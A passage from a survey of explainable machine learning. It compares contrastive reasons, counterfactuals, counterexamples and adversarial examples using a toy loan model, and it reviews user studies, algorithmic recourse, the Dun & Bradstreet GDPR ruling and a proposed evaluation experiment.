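A contrastive reason is less informative than a counterfactual because it lists the features to change without giving their new values. For example, we can't tell from the contrastive reason {income} whether the applicant needs an income of 5 or 50. A counterfactual may also change more features than a contrastive reason contains. The nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance, (4.2, 1.6), changes both income and debt, although changing either one would have been enough.

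The theorem also implies that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive reason. An auditor who wants to know whether age had any part in a decision can look for either kind. Ignatiev and colleagues report that contrastive reasons correlate strongly with SHAP's scores, unlike the counterfactuals on the German credit data. This may be because contrastive reasons must be minimal, while DiCE's varied counterfactuals can include unnecessary changes.

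A separate duality connects counterexamples with global explanations, which cover a whole class of decisions instead of the decision for one applicant. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) defines a global explanation as a minimal set of conditions that guarantees a decision for every input that meets them. In this literature, a counterexample is a minimal set of conditions that guarantees a different decision. Every counterexample contradicts every global explanation on at least one feature.

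For the bank, "income below 1" guarantees refusal as long as debt can't be negative, while "income at least 5 and debt at most 2" guarantees approval. These conditions must contradict each other, as they do on income, because otherwise some applicant could meet both and the model would have to both refuse and approve the loan. This kind of counterexample covers many applicants, whereas (5, 2.5) is a single case, but both refute general claims about the model.

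### How far exact methods scale

Checking that a decision holds for every possible value of the other features is easy for the bank's rule and very slow for a large network. Marques-Silva reports fast algorithms for finding one explanation of a decision tree or a naive Bayes classifier, and practical ones for random forests. Bassan and Katz (2022) explain in *Towards Formal XAI* that a standard method for neural networks calls a verification program once for each feature, and each call must solve an NP-complete problem.

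Bassan and Katz save time by accepting explanations that may be slightly larger than necessary. Any feature that can reverse the decision by itself must belong to every sufficient reason, so counting such features gives a minimum size. Pairs of features that can reverse it only together raise this minimum. If the minimum is 5 and the program has found a sufficient reason with 7 features, that reason is at most 1.4 times as large as the smallest one. In their tests on small image classifiers, this approach was often 40% faster than existing tools.

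In *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) find contrastive explanations using tools built to detect adversarial examples. These tools can determine whether any image within a set distance of the original gets a different prediction. The algorithm fixes a group of pixels and checks whether such an image still exists. If it does, those pixels can be left out of the explanation. Testing groups of pixels in parallel reduces the number of successive calls to the tools.

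The table shows the average time with 30 parallel processes. The last column is the share of tests in which a simpler version without parallel calls failed to finish within four hours.

| Network | Average time | Pixels in the explanation | Simpler version timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 18 seconds | 130 | 100% |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 68 seconds | 216 | 100% |
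| Digits, small fully connected | 91 seconds | 66 | 35% |
| Digits, fully connected | 588 seconds | 186 | 20% |
| Digits, convolutional | 933 seconds | 572 | 100% |

This is progress, but the networks are tiny by current standards, and the guarantees cover only small changes to each pixel. The explanations can also be too long to be useful. A digit image has 784 pixels, and a reader can't learn much from a list of 572 of them. Bassan and Katz suggest grouping related features into bundles, which makes explanations shorter and can also speed up the computation.

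*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) extends the definitions to answer "Why P but not Q?" by computing causes for both outcomes and comparing them. The paper demonstrates the method on logical formulas, not neural networks. Exact reasons can be practical for a lender's model with a few dozen features, but on this evidence they are still impractical for large image or language models.

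### Do counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in kind?

Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals by solving the same optimisation problem as a standard attack on a classifier. Researchers disagree about whether these counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples in anything but name.

Freiesleben (2020) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that two properties separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual must also be as close to the original input as possible, while an adversarial example can be further away and still fool the model. In his loan example, the counterfactual is an applicant with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. The adversarial example is an applicant who gets the loan by claiming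 to have two more pets than they do.

Others stress how much counterfactuals and adversarial examples have in common. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent. They also derive limits on how far apart the solutions can be, and check these limits on real data. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider the two formally equivalent. They argue that one is a better explanation than the other if the change means something to people, as a change in salary does and a change in scattered pixels usually doesn't.

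In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that when distance means the number of changed features, if an adversarial example changes a given number of features, those features can reverse the decision, and vice versa. However, their definition counts any nearby input with a different prediction as adversarial, even if the new prediction is correct. By that definition, a debt of 1.5 is an adversarial example for a refused applicant who would have repaid the loan with that much debt.

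Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the definition requires an error. Freiesleben's version is more useful to a bank, because it separates sound advice from a defect in the model. But no search can apply it using the model alone, because someone has to know whether applicants with income 4 and debt 1.5 really repay. A person can usually tell the correct label of a photograph by looking at it, but a lender rarely has outcomes for people it refused.

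An input can be both a valid counterfactual and an adversarial example. If claiming two more pets changes the bank's decision, that input is both, and it may even be the nearest counterfactual. It would be terrible advice, but a developer should want to see it because it exposes a flaw.

### How each type can be unfaithful

Counterexamples are the easiest of the three to verify, because one run of the model shows whether a counterexample refutes the claim. Failing to find one is weak evidence that the claim is true, unless an exact method has covered every possible input. One run can also confirm that a counterfactual is valid, but it is harder to check whether it is the nearest one.

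Post hoc attributions are harder to interpret precisely because they summarise many possible changes in one number per feature. Marques-Silva criticises the popular methods for offering no guarantees, and mentions an explanation that was consistent with both a refused and an approved loan application. Eckstein and colleagues test attributions by copying the highlighted region into another image. This is more informative than checking whether a heatmap looks sensible, but it measures only one kind of change.

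Attributions built into a model avoid part of this problem. In the self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, the explanation gives the weights that the model used to compute its output, so it is exact for that input, but the weights may change when the input does. Suppose such a network gives debt a weight of −2 at the applicant's current debt of 2, but −2.8 at a debt of 1.5. The refused application scores −1, as before. Someone who relied on the first weight would expect a debt of 1.5 to score 0, but the actual score would be 4 − 4.2 − 1 = −1.2. The penalty that keeps the weights stable near each input reduces this error but does not rule it out.

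An explanation that comes directly from the model can also include irrelevant details. In Marques-Silva's example, one path through a decision tree for noughts and crosses tests five squares, although the values of two of them already guarantee the prediction. Reading out the path would accurately describe what the tree computed, but it would suggest that all five squares mattered.

With a fixed linear rule, such as the bank's or the one GdVAE uses in latent space, the same coefficients give both the attributions and the nearest counterfactual, once someone has chosen a baseline for the attributions and a distance for the counterfactual.

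### Which explanation suits which task

An applicant who wants to qualify next time needs a counterfactual limited to changes they can make. Neither an attribution of −2 for debt nor a counterexample involving someone else shows how much debt to repay. A sufficient reason is more useful to an applicant who wants to know whether the refusal would stand regardless of other details. The applicant with income 0.5 can learn from it that no reduction in debt would be enough at that income.

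Attributions suit a developer who has thousands of decisions to review and needs to know where to look first. If heatmaps keep highlighting the background of bird photographs, the developer can use counterfactuals to test whether changing the background changes the prediction. SCOUT's contrast between two photographs is better suited than a single-class heatmap to teaching people to distinguish similar classes.

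A regulator checking a general claim about a model needs to look for counterexamples. Suppose the bank says its model never uses age. Two applicants who differ only in age but get different decisions would disprove this, and each would also be a counterfactual for the other. A thousand attributions with a score of zero for age would not prove the claim, since the model might use age only for applicants outside that sample.

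## Testing whether counterfactuals help people

A counterfactual can be valid, close to the original and faithful, and still not help the person who reads it. Only experiments with people can show whether it helps, and most researchers who propose counterfactual methods don't run any. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21% included any tests with users, and about 7% tested a specific property of the proposed method.

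People can use a counterfactual to predict what the model will do, to get a better decision for themselves, to find the model's errors, or to judge when to trust it. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a loan applicant may learn how to get approved without being able to predict the bank's decisions about other applicants.

### Predicting the model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 students on two models, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted incomes from the Adult data. The students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for other cases. They then studied the 16 cases again with explanations and repeated their predictions. In a variant of the test, they predicted outputs for altered versions of inputs they had already seen.

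Decision Boundary, the method closest to a counterfactual, finds the fewest edits to the input that change the model's output, and shows them one at a time. Anchor gives a rule that predicts the model's output with high confidence. Prototype is a model that classifies an input by its similarity to typical cases and shows the most similar one. Composite combines all the methods. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, from starting levels of 63% on film reviews and 71% on incomes. The last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test.

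| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes and Prototype's gain on altered inputs were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect of counterfactuals, since the 95% interval for Decision Boundary on incomes runs from about −5 to +15 points. Some of the gains may come from studying the same 16 cases twice. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

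Warren and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a larger study. They asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. After each of 40 practice predictions, one group saw a counterfactual, such as how many fewer drinks would have put the person under the limit. A second group saw a causal explanation, which named the number of drinks as the reason, and a third saw only the result. Everyone then made 40 more predictions without feedback, and the accuracy figures cover both phases.

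| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the group that saw only results. Warren and colleagues report an effect size of 0.22 standard deviations, but their printed means and standard deviations imply nearly 0.6. Even so, the gain is less than five percentage points on a task where a person who guessed would be right about half the time.

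Counterfactuals did not produce significantly better predictions than causal explanations, but people found them much more satisfying and trustworthy, by 0.76 and 0.88 standard deviations. A bank that surveyed its customers on satisfaction and trust would therefore overestimate how much counterfactuals helped them understand the model. By contrast, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes a study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions but did not reliably make them more confident.

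Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, assigned 236 people to four groups and had them estimate house prices with a model's help. Depending on their group, participants saw no explanation, feature importance scores, single counterfactuals, or interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature. When they later predicted the model's output for new houses without explanations, no group did significantly better than the others.

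Counterfactuals may therefore help people predict a simple model a little, but these studies do not show that counterfactuals work better than other explanations. Simulated observers, such as the language models Hase and Potts used, make larger tests practical, but they may not respond to an explanation as a loan applicant would.

### Changing one's own outcome

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested whether counterfactuals help people get better results from a model. Participants played zookeepers who fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree determined how much the pack grew or shrank. In the tree's training data, more of plant 2 increased growth only if the meal also included one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5.

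The game had 12 rounds. After every second round, players saw what they could have chosen to get a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw plausible ones, which had to be actual cases from the training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible ones to teach players more about the data.

Instead, players who saw the closest counterfactuals ended up with larger packs. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12, although the groups' averages over the whole game did not differ significantly. The two groups rated the explanations about equally and were about equally good at naming the plants that mattered. The researchers excluded 10 of the 100 recruits from the closest group and 16 from the plausible group, mostly for careless answers. The analysis covered the remaining 74.

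Kuhl and colleagues suggest that small changes are easier to compare with one's own choice. This is a concern for designs such as VCNet, which accept larger changes to make counterfactuals more realistic. But the players knew nothing about alien diets, and every change was equally easy to make. A loan applicant knows that debt can't be negative and that some changes take years, so plausibility probably matters more outside the game. In an earlier experiment with the same game, the closest counterfactuals also worked better than no explanation.

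Applicants differ in which changes they find difficult. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a two-day study in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications. It supports measuring how much effort a change takes separately for each person, because the applicant and the model's designer may disagree about it. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) question whether counterfactuals are the best way to help people change a decision.

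### Finding the model's errors

Researchers have less often tested whether counterfactuals help people understand a model. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) asked people to discover which biases an image classifier had learned, and describes itself as the first extensive test of counterfactuals and automatically discovered concepts on such a task. Its counterfactuals came from an invertible neural network, the type that ECINN uses. The task measured how well people understood the classifier, whereas SCOUT's teaching experiment measured how well people learned to recognise birds.

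*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) gives indirect evidence from 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a network guesses what people are drawing. When the network failed, some users saw training examples of the object they had tried to draw, while others saw similar drawings of different objects. Examples of the intended object made people feel they understood the system better and rate it as more capable. The drawings of different objects did not always improve people's opinions of the system, possibly because they sometimes exposed the network's limitations.

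A similar drawing with a different label works somewhat like a counterfactual. Exposing limitations helps a developer look for errors, so such a drawing may be most useful to them when it lowers users' opinion of the system. The experiment measured only opinions, so it does not show whether anyone could say what was wrong with the network.

### Knowing when to trust the model

An explanation should help people accept a model's correct decisions and reject its wrong ones, rather than trust all of them more. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. People who saw contrastive rules felt they understood the app better but were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

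In the house price study, participants could leave an estimate to the model or make it themselves. The group that had seen interval counterfactuals chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, while single counterfactuals and importance scores made no significant difference. The estimated odds ratio for intervals was about 54, but it comes from a statistical model that gives each participant a separate baseline, so it does not mean that reliance rose 54-fold. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

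People generally made larger errors on their own than when they followed the model, so relying on it more was probably sensible. But the analysis did not show whether the interval group could recognise the model's bad estimates. Intervals also helped people estimate the true price when they could see the model's prediction and the explanation. The estimated benefit of single counterfactuals was three quarters as large and narrowly missed significance. The types of explanation did not differ significantly, although Röber and colleagues call intervals clearly superior.

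Counterfactuals may be less convincing when a system appears to have goals. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues had 54 people write explanations of a car's behaviour in 14 driving scenes and 382 others rate them. The raters gave significantly higher quality ratings to explanations based on the car's purpose than to counterfactuals. The study measured the perceived quality of explanations written by people, so it does not show which kind would help a passenger notice a dangerous decision.

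None of these experiments tested a generator trained together with its predictor, such as CounterNet or VCNet. Hase and Bansal, Kuhl and colleagues, and Röber and colleagues all used post hoc counterfactuals, while Warren and colleagues changed one feature in steps until the app's formula gave a different result. Hase and Bansal's Prototype model is built-in, but its explanations are examples, not counterfactuals. The invertible network in the bias study comes closest to a built-in counterfactual design. The case for building counterfactuals in therefore rests on measurements of models, and these studies give no evidence that people benefit more from built-in counterfactuals than from post hoc ones.

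### How correct advice can fail

"A debt of 15,000 would have been enough" is true of the applicant with income 4 and debt 2, but the bank can still refuse an applicant who acts on it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that people learn from a counterfactual where they need to get to, but not how to get there. Suppose the applicant can repay 5,000 only by selling a van used for weekend deliveries, which lowers annual income by 2,000. The new application has income 3.8 and debt 1.5, so it scores −0.2 and the bank refuses it again. Karimi and colleagues therefore recommend actions instead of target values and take the side effects of those actions into account. This requires knowledge of cause and effect that the bank's model does not contain.

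Advice can also stop working when the model changes. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that methods usually assume that the model will stay the same and that changes come only from the person seeking a better decision. Kuhl and colleagues' players also faced the same decision tree throughout the game, so their success doesn't show what happens when a bank retrains its model. RoCourseNet adds a safety margin to allow for model changes. A bank could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which would protect the applicant however much the model changed.

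A single counterfactual can look like the only way to get approved. An applicant who expects to earn 50,000 next year might use up their savings on repayments because nobody told them the higher income would be enough by itself. Offering several counterfactuals helps, and so does offering an interval. For instance, the bank could say it would approve any income from 40,000 to 50,000 with any debt from 10,000 to 15,000. Even this interval leaves out an income of 50,000 with the applicant's current debt of 20,000, which the bank would also approve.

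The most serious problem for a lender is a change that improves the score but not the applicant's ability to repay. Suppose the applicant transfers 5,000 of debt to a partner who shares the household's expenses. The recorded debt falls to 1.5 and the bank approves the loan, but the household owes as much as before. The applicant followed a faithful counterfactual, yet the risk of default is unchanged. If many applicants do this, recorded debt will become a worse predictor of repayment, and the bank will probably retrain its model, making the advice invalid for others.

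### What European law asks for

The Court of Justice's full judgment in the refused phone contract case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets out what a person can demand after an automated decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a decision solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The court interprets this as a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that people can give their view of the decision and contest it.

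The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data was used and how. Neither the algorithm alone nor a detailed account of every step meets these requirements, and the company must provide the explanation even if the model is complicated.

The court said that the Austrian court "could" find the suggested counterfactual information sufficient, which permits such an answer but doesn't require it in every case. A statement that mentions only debt may also fall short, because it doesn't show whether the model used income, age or address. A safer response would list the data used and give several counterfactuals.

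The case also shows why faithfulness matters legally. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave certain personal data equal weight, and the score it supplied suggested very good credit. According to the Austrian court, the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that, if the two results differed, the company had to explain how it reached the actual one. By the same reasoning, a counterfactual from a simplified model would not explain the original model's decision.

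Companies can't refuse to give an explanation just by citing trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. An Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

Two weeks after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough and that an answer must address the individual's case. It repeated that companies could include how different data would have changed the result. It also warned that it could fine companies that failed to provide the required information.

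### An experiment that would compare them fairly

To find out whether built-in counterfactuals help more than the alternatives, researchers could give every participant the same loan model and vary only the explanation. CounterNet suits this test because training its generator doesn't change the predictor. The model should be small enough for an exact search to find the nearest counterfactuals, and the borrowers should be simulated, so that the researchers know how each change affects repayment. Participants would see one of the following:

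- the decision alone
- an attribution for each feature
- a counterexample to a tempting general claim, such as "an income of 50,000 is enough"
- a counterfactual from a post hoc search
- a counterfactual from CounterNet's generator

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should compare the two sets of counterfactuals for validity, distance and number of changes. If the sets are nearly identical, the experiment can't show much difference between them. All participants should spend about the same time with the material and see the same number of applications.

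| Use | Task | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Predict decisions on new and altered applications, with no explanation in view | Share of correct predictions |
| Changing an outcome | Play an applicant with a fixed salary and limited savings, then reapply | Share approved, money spent beyond the cheapest route, and change in the true chance of repayment |
| Finding errors | Look for a flaw that the researchers planted, such as automatic approval when debt is exactly 0 | Flaws correctly named, with false reports counted separately |
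| Knowing when to trust it | Accept or overrule decisions, half of which are wrong | Acceptance rate for correct decisions minus the rate for wrong ones |

Someone who accepts 90% of the correct decisions and 40% of the wrong ones scores 50 points on the trust measure, while someone who accepts every decision scores 0. For the reapplication task, the researchers should retrain the model for half of the participants before they reapply. The researchers should ask about satisfaction only after the tasks and report it separately.

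The prediction task should follow Hase and Bansal's precautions by using test cases that differ from the explained ones and a model that is wrong often enough that people can't predict its outputs just by working out the correct answers. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) recommends alternating between practice and test questions so that people don't forget what they learned.

The experiment needs far more people than earlier ones. In Warren and colleagues' study, the difference in accuracy between counterfactual and causal explanations was about 0.26 standard deviations. With roughly 42 people per group, a study would have about a 20% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. An 80% chance requires about 240 people per group, or 1,200 for all five groups, and more if the researchers correct for multiple comparisons.

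Counterfactual training and HyConEx need a different comparison because they change the predictor. For counterfactual training, researchers could train one model normally and one with counterfactuals, then use the same search to find counterfactuals for both. For each model, half the participants would see decisions with counterfactuals and half would see only decisions. If people predict the counterfactually trained model's decisions better without seeing counterfactuals, its decision rule is easier to learn. If seeing counterfactuals improves people's predictions more for that model than for the ordinary one, the training has made the explanations more useful.
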